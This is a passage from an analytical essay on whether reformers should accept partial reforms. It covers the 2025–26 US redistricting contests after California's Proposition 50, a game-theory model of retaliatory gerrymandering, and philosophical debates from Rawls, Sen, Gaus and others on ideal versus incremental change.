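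The weakness of this clause is that California keeps its new map until after the 2030 census even if Texas restores its old one, so Texas gets no reward for backing down. Unless the law changes, California's commission will draw a neutral map in 2031 while Texas legislators draw their own. The argument against California giving up gerrymandering alone will then be as strong as it was in 2025, and somebody will probably use it to ask voters for an extension. A clause that restored the commission's map once Texas restored its old one would have been a clearer offer, but it would have left California with a gerrymander for as long as Texas refused.

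The other objection was that reformers would lose credibility. Before Common Cause announced its conditions, it had said "You can't fight gerrymandering with more gerrymandering", according to *Prop. 50*, a hostile column in The Korea Daily. Members of its California advisory board resigned over the new policy (Washington Examiner's *California Common Cause board members resign in wake of redistricting battle*). The commission stayed popular with voters, but politicians may have learned that people who like commissions will suspend them when their party needs seats, which gives politicians a reason to take that support less seriously.

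### When can a threat of retaliation keep the peace?

Conditional cooperation means holding back as long as the other side does, and retaliating if it doesn't. Suppose a gerrymander takes five seats from the other party, but the resulting lawsuits, angry voters and endangered incumbents hurt the party that drew it as much as losing one seat would. Each cell shows the Democrats' payoff first, then the Republicans'.

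| | Republicans hold back | Republicans gerrymander |
|---|---|---|
| **Democrats hold back** | 0, 0 | −5, 4 |
| **Democrats gerrymander** | 4, −5 | −1, −1 |

In a single round, each party does better by gerrymandering, whatever the other does. If Republicans gerrymander, Democrats get −5 by holding back and −1 by gerrymandering too, which is the argument against unilateral disarmament. But both parties would prefer a truce, which gives each of them 0, to mutual gerrymandering.

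Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, and once one party gerrymanders, the other will do so forever. A party that breaks the truce gains 4 now and loses 1 in every later round. If it discounts each round by a factor of *δ* relative to the one before, it should keep the truce when *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is above 4, or when *δ* is above 0.8.

If parties redraw maps only once a decade and discount the future by 3% a year, *δ* is 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 0.74, and the truce collapses. If they can retaliate within two years, *δ* is about 0.94 and the truce holds. Being willing to redraw maps between censuses could therefore make fair maps more stable, because a party that cheated would benefit for less time.

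The model fits the real contest badly in several ways. Seats are zero-sum, so if gerrymandering didn't also subtract 1 from a party's payoff, both parties would get 0 whether they both held back or both gerrymandered, and a truce would gain them nothing. The party that retaliates also loses that 1, much as voters lose something when they desert their own party to punish it.

The United States also has many players instead of two. California's map unseats Californian Republicans, who had no vote on the Texas map, and it can influence Texas legislators only if they care about their national party. A party can punish its own legislators for cooperating. After Indiana's Republican-led Senate rejected a new map in December 2025, Trump endorsed challengers who defeated several of the senators responsible.

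The parties disagree about who cheated first. Democrats regard Texas as the aggressor, but a Republican could point out that Maryland's Democrats had tried to give the state's only Republican congressman a seat that was harder to win before a judge ruled against them in 2022 (Stanton (2026), in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*). If both sides believe they are only retaliating, conditional cooperation can lead to endless gerrymandering.

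### The contests after California

The threat of retaliation did not deter Texas, which adopted its map after California's leaders had announced their plans. Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio then adopted maps that together were intended to gain Republicans four more seats. In April 2026 Virginia's voters approved an amendment allowing Democrats to respond with a map intended to gain them four seats.

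The Franklin News-Post reported that Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, voted for the state's bipartisan commission in 2020 but later campaigned to suspend its role in drawing congressional maps until after the 2030 census. One supporter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had voted Yes "to help balance the scales a bit until things get back to normal".

The amendment won 51.7% of the vote (Ballotpedia). The new map was likely to turn the Democrats' 6–5 lead among the state's House members into 10–1, but the state's Supreme Court voided the result 4–3 in May (Axios' *Virginia Supreme Court throws out redistricting referendum results* (2026)). Virginia's constitution requires an election between the legislature's two votes on an amendment, and the first vote came after early voting in that election had begun. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene a week later (Levitt (2026),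 in *McDougle v. Nardo*), so Virginians who had voted against their own principle did not get the new map.

Within two weeks of Virginia's referendum, Florida adopted a map designed to give Republicans four more seats, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama soon redrew theirs too. States may have used each retaliation to justify the next, but these four also acted just after the US Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts with Black or Latino majorities, so they might have redrawn their maps whatever Virginia did.

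| Date | State | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | California | Replace the commission's map until after the 2030 census | Passed |
| April 2026 | Virginia | Let legislators redraw the map until after the 2030 census | Passed, then voided |
| November 2026 | Missouri | Keep the Republicans' new map | Failed |
| November 2026 | Maryland | Make it easier for legislators to redraw the map | Passed |
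| November 2026 | Colorado | Restrict mid-decade redrawing | Failed |

Missouri's vote is the most encouraging for supporters of fair maps. Trump had easily won the state, yet about 62% of voters rejected a map that would have helped his party.

### Which predictions can be checked?

Supporters of Proposition 50 warned in the voter guide that unless Californians acted, Trump would "seize total power for two more years". They were wrong, because Democrats would have won control of the House without the five extra seats in California. Democrats needed 218 seats, and Stanton reported that they had won 254 by 9 November, with 19 still undecided.

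This doesn't make a Yes vote foolish, because nobody in 2025 could have known how large the Democrats' victory would be. Even in June 2026 the Associated Press judged that Republicans had won the redistricting battle (ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026)). But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so voters could have known there was a good chance the extra seats would not be needed.

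Republicans gained much less from their maps than the designers had hoped. They aimed to gain 16 seats across eight Republican states but lost 11, according to *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* (Bisognano, 2026), a memo from a Democratic redistricting group written the day after the election. That count compares the results with earlier elections, so it combines the effect of the maps with a large national swing to the Democrats. In Texas, Republicans still won 24 of 38 seats with about 47% of the vote.

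Politicians in both parties have since become more cautious. Indiana's governor said "you'd have to be an idiot" to expect the idea to return in the next session (National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026)). New Jersey's Democratic governor, who had been open to a new map, ruled one out after seeing others backfire. A gerrymander spreads a party's voters thinly to win more districts, so the party can lose many of those districts at once if there is a strong swing against it. In the model, this risk makes gerrymandering less attractive and a truce easier to keep. But the politicians are holding back because the maps failed, not because California deterred them.

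Opponents' prediction that retaliation would spread has partly come true. Maryland's Democrats can now redraw their map more easily, New York's have started amending the state constitution, and Wisconsin's incoming governor has promised to sign a new map. After his party's victory, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, still thought it unwise to "unilaterally, put our weapons down", according to ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026). Nobody can check until 2031 whether California's own change is temporary.

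A national ban had not advanced by early December 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, wants to move a bill against partisan and mid-decade gerrymandering in the new Congress's first year, but he too said Democrats would not "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans continued. Trump can veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 House votes if every member voted, and Democrats would have at most 273, counting every seat undecided on 9 November.

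A House vote for the ban in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that Democrats had returned to their principle, since they could support it without expecting to lose seats. How Maryland and Wisconsin draw their maps before 2028 will be better evidence, because holding back there would mean giving up potential seats.

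## Should one take the improvement at hand or keep to the path towards the ideal?

Political philosophers debate a more general version of the reformer's choice. Someone in an unjust society could improve it wherever she can, or she could first work out what a perfectly just society would look like and then judge each step by whether it leads there.

### Judging a step by where it leads

In recent philosophy, the idea that an ideal should guide reform comes mainly from John Rawls. His *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts with ideal theory, the study of the principles that would govern a perfectly just society in which nearly everyone followed them. Non-ideal theory, which deals with actual injustice, comes afterwards and uses that ideal as its goal.

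A. John Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) applies this to choosing policies. *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) lists four tests that Simmons draws from Rawls. A step has to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective, and it should deal with graver injustices before lesser ones. But Simmons counts a policy as effective only if it helps a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, which gives reformers "an integrated, rather than piecemeal, goal". They may therefore have to choose a policy that is morally worse in the short term if the better one would permanently block a path to that goal.

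This differs from the accept-or-hold-out rule, which gives a partial reform some credit even if nothing follows it. Someone who took Simmons's view to the extreme would ignore that credit and consider only whether accepting the reform makes the full one more likely. The PR supporter who valued AV at 0.3 should accept it under the rule but refuse it under the extreme view, because she thinks AV makes PR less likely. Simmons doesn't go quite that far, because he puts graver injustices first, which gives some weight to relief now.

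Hendrix doubts that reformers know enough to use these tests. To tell whether a step leads to the ideal, they need a theory of what stands in the way. If the main obstacle is unexamined custom, as John Stuart Mill thought, a small reform that makes people think may prepare them for a larger one. But if people's beliefs mostly reflect economic arrangements, as Karl Marx thought, the same reform may bring the ideal no closer unless it changes those arrangements. Michel Foucault thought that institutions and accepted knowledge support each other, which gives reformers reason to distrust their picture of the ideal as well. Hendrix suggests that even if the ideal comes first logically, reformers may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to reduce.

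### Comparing options without an ideal

The economist Amartya Sen thinks people can choose between real options without any picture of perfect justice. openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* gives two of Sen's examples. Someone who considers the Mona Lisa the world's best painting still has to decide whether she prefers a Picasso to a Van Gogh. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley.

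David Wiens, in the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), explains why Sen thinks an ideal wouldn't be enough for comparing real options. Societies can fall short of perfect justice in liberty, equality, welfare or security, and people can't learn from a description of the perfect society how much liberty to give up for more equality. They need some way of weighing these values, and once they have it, they can compare the options directly.

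Sen's argument is convincing about the value of a partial reform in itself. In 2011, a British voter could compare the Alternative Vote (AV) with first-past-the-post without deciding whether the single transferable vote or party lists would be best. The argument is less convincing about where AV might lead. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a minor peak, and Simmons argues that to avoid this, the climber has to locate the highest peak.

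Sen could reply that the voter should compare whole courses of events, such as permanent AV and ten more years of FPTP followed by PR. The voter wouldn't need an idea of a perfect society to do this. PR is a voting system that she thinks is better and that many countries already use, and most campaigns have goals of this kind. For these campaigns, the disagreement between Sen and Simmons matters less than whether anyone can predict what a reform will lead to.

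### When each change alone makes things worse

Walking uphill can fail because institutions depend on each other. Suppose a country has an appointed second chamber that can delay laws but can't block them. A reformer wants an elected chamber with a veto, as a strong check on the government. She scores the four possible arrangements out of 100:

| | Can only delay laws | Can veto laws |
|---|---|---|
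| **Members appointed** | 50 (now) | 20 |
| **Members elected** | 45 | 70 |

Suppose a reformer wants to give an appointed legislative chamber both elections and a veto. Elections alone would cost money and fill a chamber that can't do much, while a veto alone would let people whom nobody elected block laws. Both changes together would be an improvement, but either one alone would make things worse, so a reformer who insists on an improvement at every step will never make either change.

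If she can, she should make both changes at once. If she can't, and she introduces elections first, she loses 5 points for now, which is worth it if the chance that the veto will follow is above 20%. If she introduces the veto first, she loses 30 points, and the chance that elections will follow has to be above 60%.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If a market can't meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting more of the other conditions may make it less efficient. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually increases production, but if its factories pollute, pollution increases too. In the table, if the reformer can never get the veto, she should leave the members appointed, even though electing them would make the chamber more like her ideal. So she can't judge a partial reform by how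 many features it shares with the full one.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus applied this kind of interaction to whole societies in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). In his model, every possible society is a point in a landscape. The height of a point represents how just that society is, and the distance between two points represents how much the two societies' institutions differ.

If institutions didn't affect each other, the landscape would be a single mountain, and reformers could reach the top by taking every available improvement. If every institution affected every other, a small change could make a society far better or far worse, and knowing where the highest peak was would hardly help. Reformers need an ideal to guide them only if the landscape is somewhere in between, with several peaks but fairly gradual slopes.

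Gaus imagines a market socialist who cares about how society decides on public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. Society can leave each decision to the market, to officials or to a democratic vote, which allows 81 arrangements. She gives a score of 50 to the current arrangement, in which officials decide on public goods and the market decides everything else. In her ideal society, which scores 100, people vote on everything except private goods.

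Voting on public goods would be a step towards the ideal, but the rich might dominate the votes, and the score would fall to 40. Letting officials set incomes would raise the score to 60 but take society further from democratic self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice".

If taking the improvement means staying at 60, and we ignore how long the ideal would take to reach, the socialist should move towards the ideal only if she has more than a one-in-three chance of getting there. This assumes that the ideal is worth 100. Gaus argues that people understand societies close to their own fairly well and distant ones very badly, so the ideal's score is among the least reliable. If the ideal were worth only 75, she would need a chance above 57%.

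Gaus also expects reformers to change their minds about the ideal as they approach it. The philosopher Karl Popper had similarly objected decades earlier that if the goal changes on the way, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one.

This is a good argument against large sacrifices for a distant ideal, but it doesn't show that reformers usually face such a dilemma. Gaus shows that with enough interacting institutions, improvement and the ideal are almost certain to conflict somewhere. But Scott Page points out in the same symposium that at any given moment, a nearby change may be both an improvement and a step towards the ideal.

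People can also disagree about which changes are steps towards the ideal. Gaus accepts that another socialist might see officials setting incomes as halfway to voters setting them, and so face no dilemma. British reformers disagreed in much the same way about whether the alternative vote was a step towards proportional representation.

Gaus compares reformers to a manufacturer that assigns most of its research teams to small improvements and a few to radical ideas. A company that made only small improvements might end up with the best possible Betamax, the Sony video format that lost to VHS. A movement can divide its efforts this way, but a voter in a referendum can't, because each voter has only one ballot.

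### Can reformers count on themselves?

Someone who holds out for the ideal also has to predict what she and her allies will do later. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Professor Procrastinate, a character Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 article.

*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version in which a graduate student asks a professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write the review, but if she agrees to, she won't do it.

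Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed.

A movement that is thinking of holding out may be in the same position. Suppose it values the partial reform on offer 30% as much as full reform, and expects nothing more if it accepts. If it refuses, it has a 50% chance of full reform if it campaigns for ten years, but only a 2% chance if it gives up after two. A possibilist would tell it to refuse and keep campaigning, while an actualist who expected it to give up would tell it to accept. If nobody knows whether it will keep going, refusing has the higher expected value only if the movement is more than about 58% likely to do so.

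The accept-or-hold-out rule is actualist in this sense, because the chance of full reform after a refusal depends on what reformers will actually do. This seems the right way to decide, because under possibilism the professor should agree to write the review however terrible the consequences would be if she then failed to write it.

But actualism can excuse bad behaviour. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. He could easily kill nobody, but actualists have to say he ought to kill the one. Similarly, a leader who is bored with campaigning could use her boredom as an argument for accepting a poor offer.

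Timmerman (2019), in *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, uses possibilism to say which act is right and actualism to decide what to do. On this view, a movement that knows it will give up on the ideal should accept the partial reform, but people can still criticise it for being unwilling to do better.

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that the professor ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but if she did say yes and write, she would have had no reason to say no, since that reason depended on her not writing.

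Possibilists and actualists disagree about things the person deciding can control. A supporter controls whether she keeps going to meetings, but not whether thousands of other people do. Even if she is a possibilist, she has to predict the movement's future. A leader who asks people to vote No because "we will fight on" is making a promise she can't keep alone.

She can make it easier to keep, though. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action "securable" if a person can form an intention now that would carry her through it. A movement can't form an intention quite as a person does, but hiring staff and signing up paying members before the vote makes its plan to keep campaigning more believable.

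### Should reformers stick to a plan?

The professor could instead become someone who carries out her plans. Edward McClennen defended this idea, called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person adopts the best plan and follows it because she adopted it, even if by then she would otherwise prefer to do something else. A resolute professor could agree to review the paper and would write the review. She would get a better result than a professor who foresaw her own laziness and declined.

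Michael Bratman gave a more modest defence of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, and others rely on what they say they will do, so it makes sense not to reconsider a plan without a good reason. Bratman later added that a person facing temptation has a reason to stick to her plan if she would later regret giving in and would be glad to have carried on.

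For example, suppose campaigners have refused a partial reform and planned a ten-year campaign for the full one. In the third year they are tired and want to stop, although their prospects haven't changed. Both philosophers could tell them to continue, at least if they would later regret stopping. But if the party they were relying on has just lost most of its seats, they have new information and should think again.

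Critics of resolute choice object that it seems odd for a person to continue with a plan just because she once decided to, if stopping is now better by her own standards.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates this objection. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and he will pay you in the morning, before the time comes to drink it. A resolute person could form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin. But once she has the money, drinking it would only make her ill. Bratman agrees with the critics that in this case she shouldn't drink it. If she foresees that she will have no reason to drink it after she is paid, she will also find it hard to form the intention.

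Unlike drinking the toxin, continuing a ten-year campaign may still achieve something. Another problem is that the campaign's members change. People who join in the eighth year never agreed to the plan and might have accepted the partial reform. Campaigners can also mistake stubbornness for resolve, which is another reason to say in advance what would change their minds.

An inspiring ideal may help people keep going even if Gaus is right that it is a poor guide to which steps to take. *The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025) argues that a shared vision of the future helps strangers to form a group and stay committed when things go badly. Its examples include Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a novel about a quasi-socialist America in 2000, which sold more than a million copies and inspired a popular movement to put its ideas into practice. This shows that a vision can bring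 people together, but it is weaker evidence that a vision helps them stay committed, since Bellamy's movement had faded by the mid-1890s.

### Who pays for the wait?

The people who decide to hold out are often not the people who suffer during the wait. Suppose thirty million people have no health insurance, and a bill would insure five million of them immediately. If it passes, there is a 20% chance that the country will insure everybody else in ten years. If reformers defeat it, there is a 50% chance that the country will insure all thirty million in ten years.

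| Expected years of insurance over forty years | If the bill passes | If reformers defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Each of the five million** | 40 | 15 |
| **Each of the other twenty-five million** | 6 | 15 |
| **Total** | 350 million | 450 million |

Defeating the bill gives the larger total, but the five million people each lose an average of 25 years of insurance. The campaigners who choose this probably have insurance themselves. Rawls objected that utilitarianism adds up gains and losses across different people as if they all belonged to one person, and the same objection applies to this total.

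But the other twenty-five million have to wait either way, and passing the bill makes it less likely that their wait will ever end. So the choice depends on who needs help most, as well as on the principle that nobody should make others wait. If the five million are seriously ill, Simmons's test, which puts graver injustices first, favours passing the bill. If the government chose them because they vote in marginal districts, their claim is no stronger than anyone else's.

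This problem remains even if one rejects ideals. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a reply to Sen, points out that a theory of justice for the real world also has to consider whether to sacrifice one generation for later ones.

The objection is much weaker if the people who would lose out by waiting agree to wait. Strikers who vote to reject a pay offer, for example, give up their own wages. The objection is also fairly weak for voting systems, since a supporter of proportional representation who voted against the Alternative Vote in 2011 has had to live under first past the post like everybody else.

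The case for taking the improvement at hand is stronger when the people rejecting it are not the ones who must wait. The MPs who opposed the Conciliation Bill of 1912 for being too narrow were all men, while women had to wait for the vote. In *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King Jr. criticised white moderates who thought they could set the timetable for someone else's freedom. Those moderates wanted slower change than King did, but reformers who vote down a smaller change on other people's behalf also set a timetable for them.
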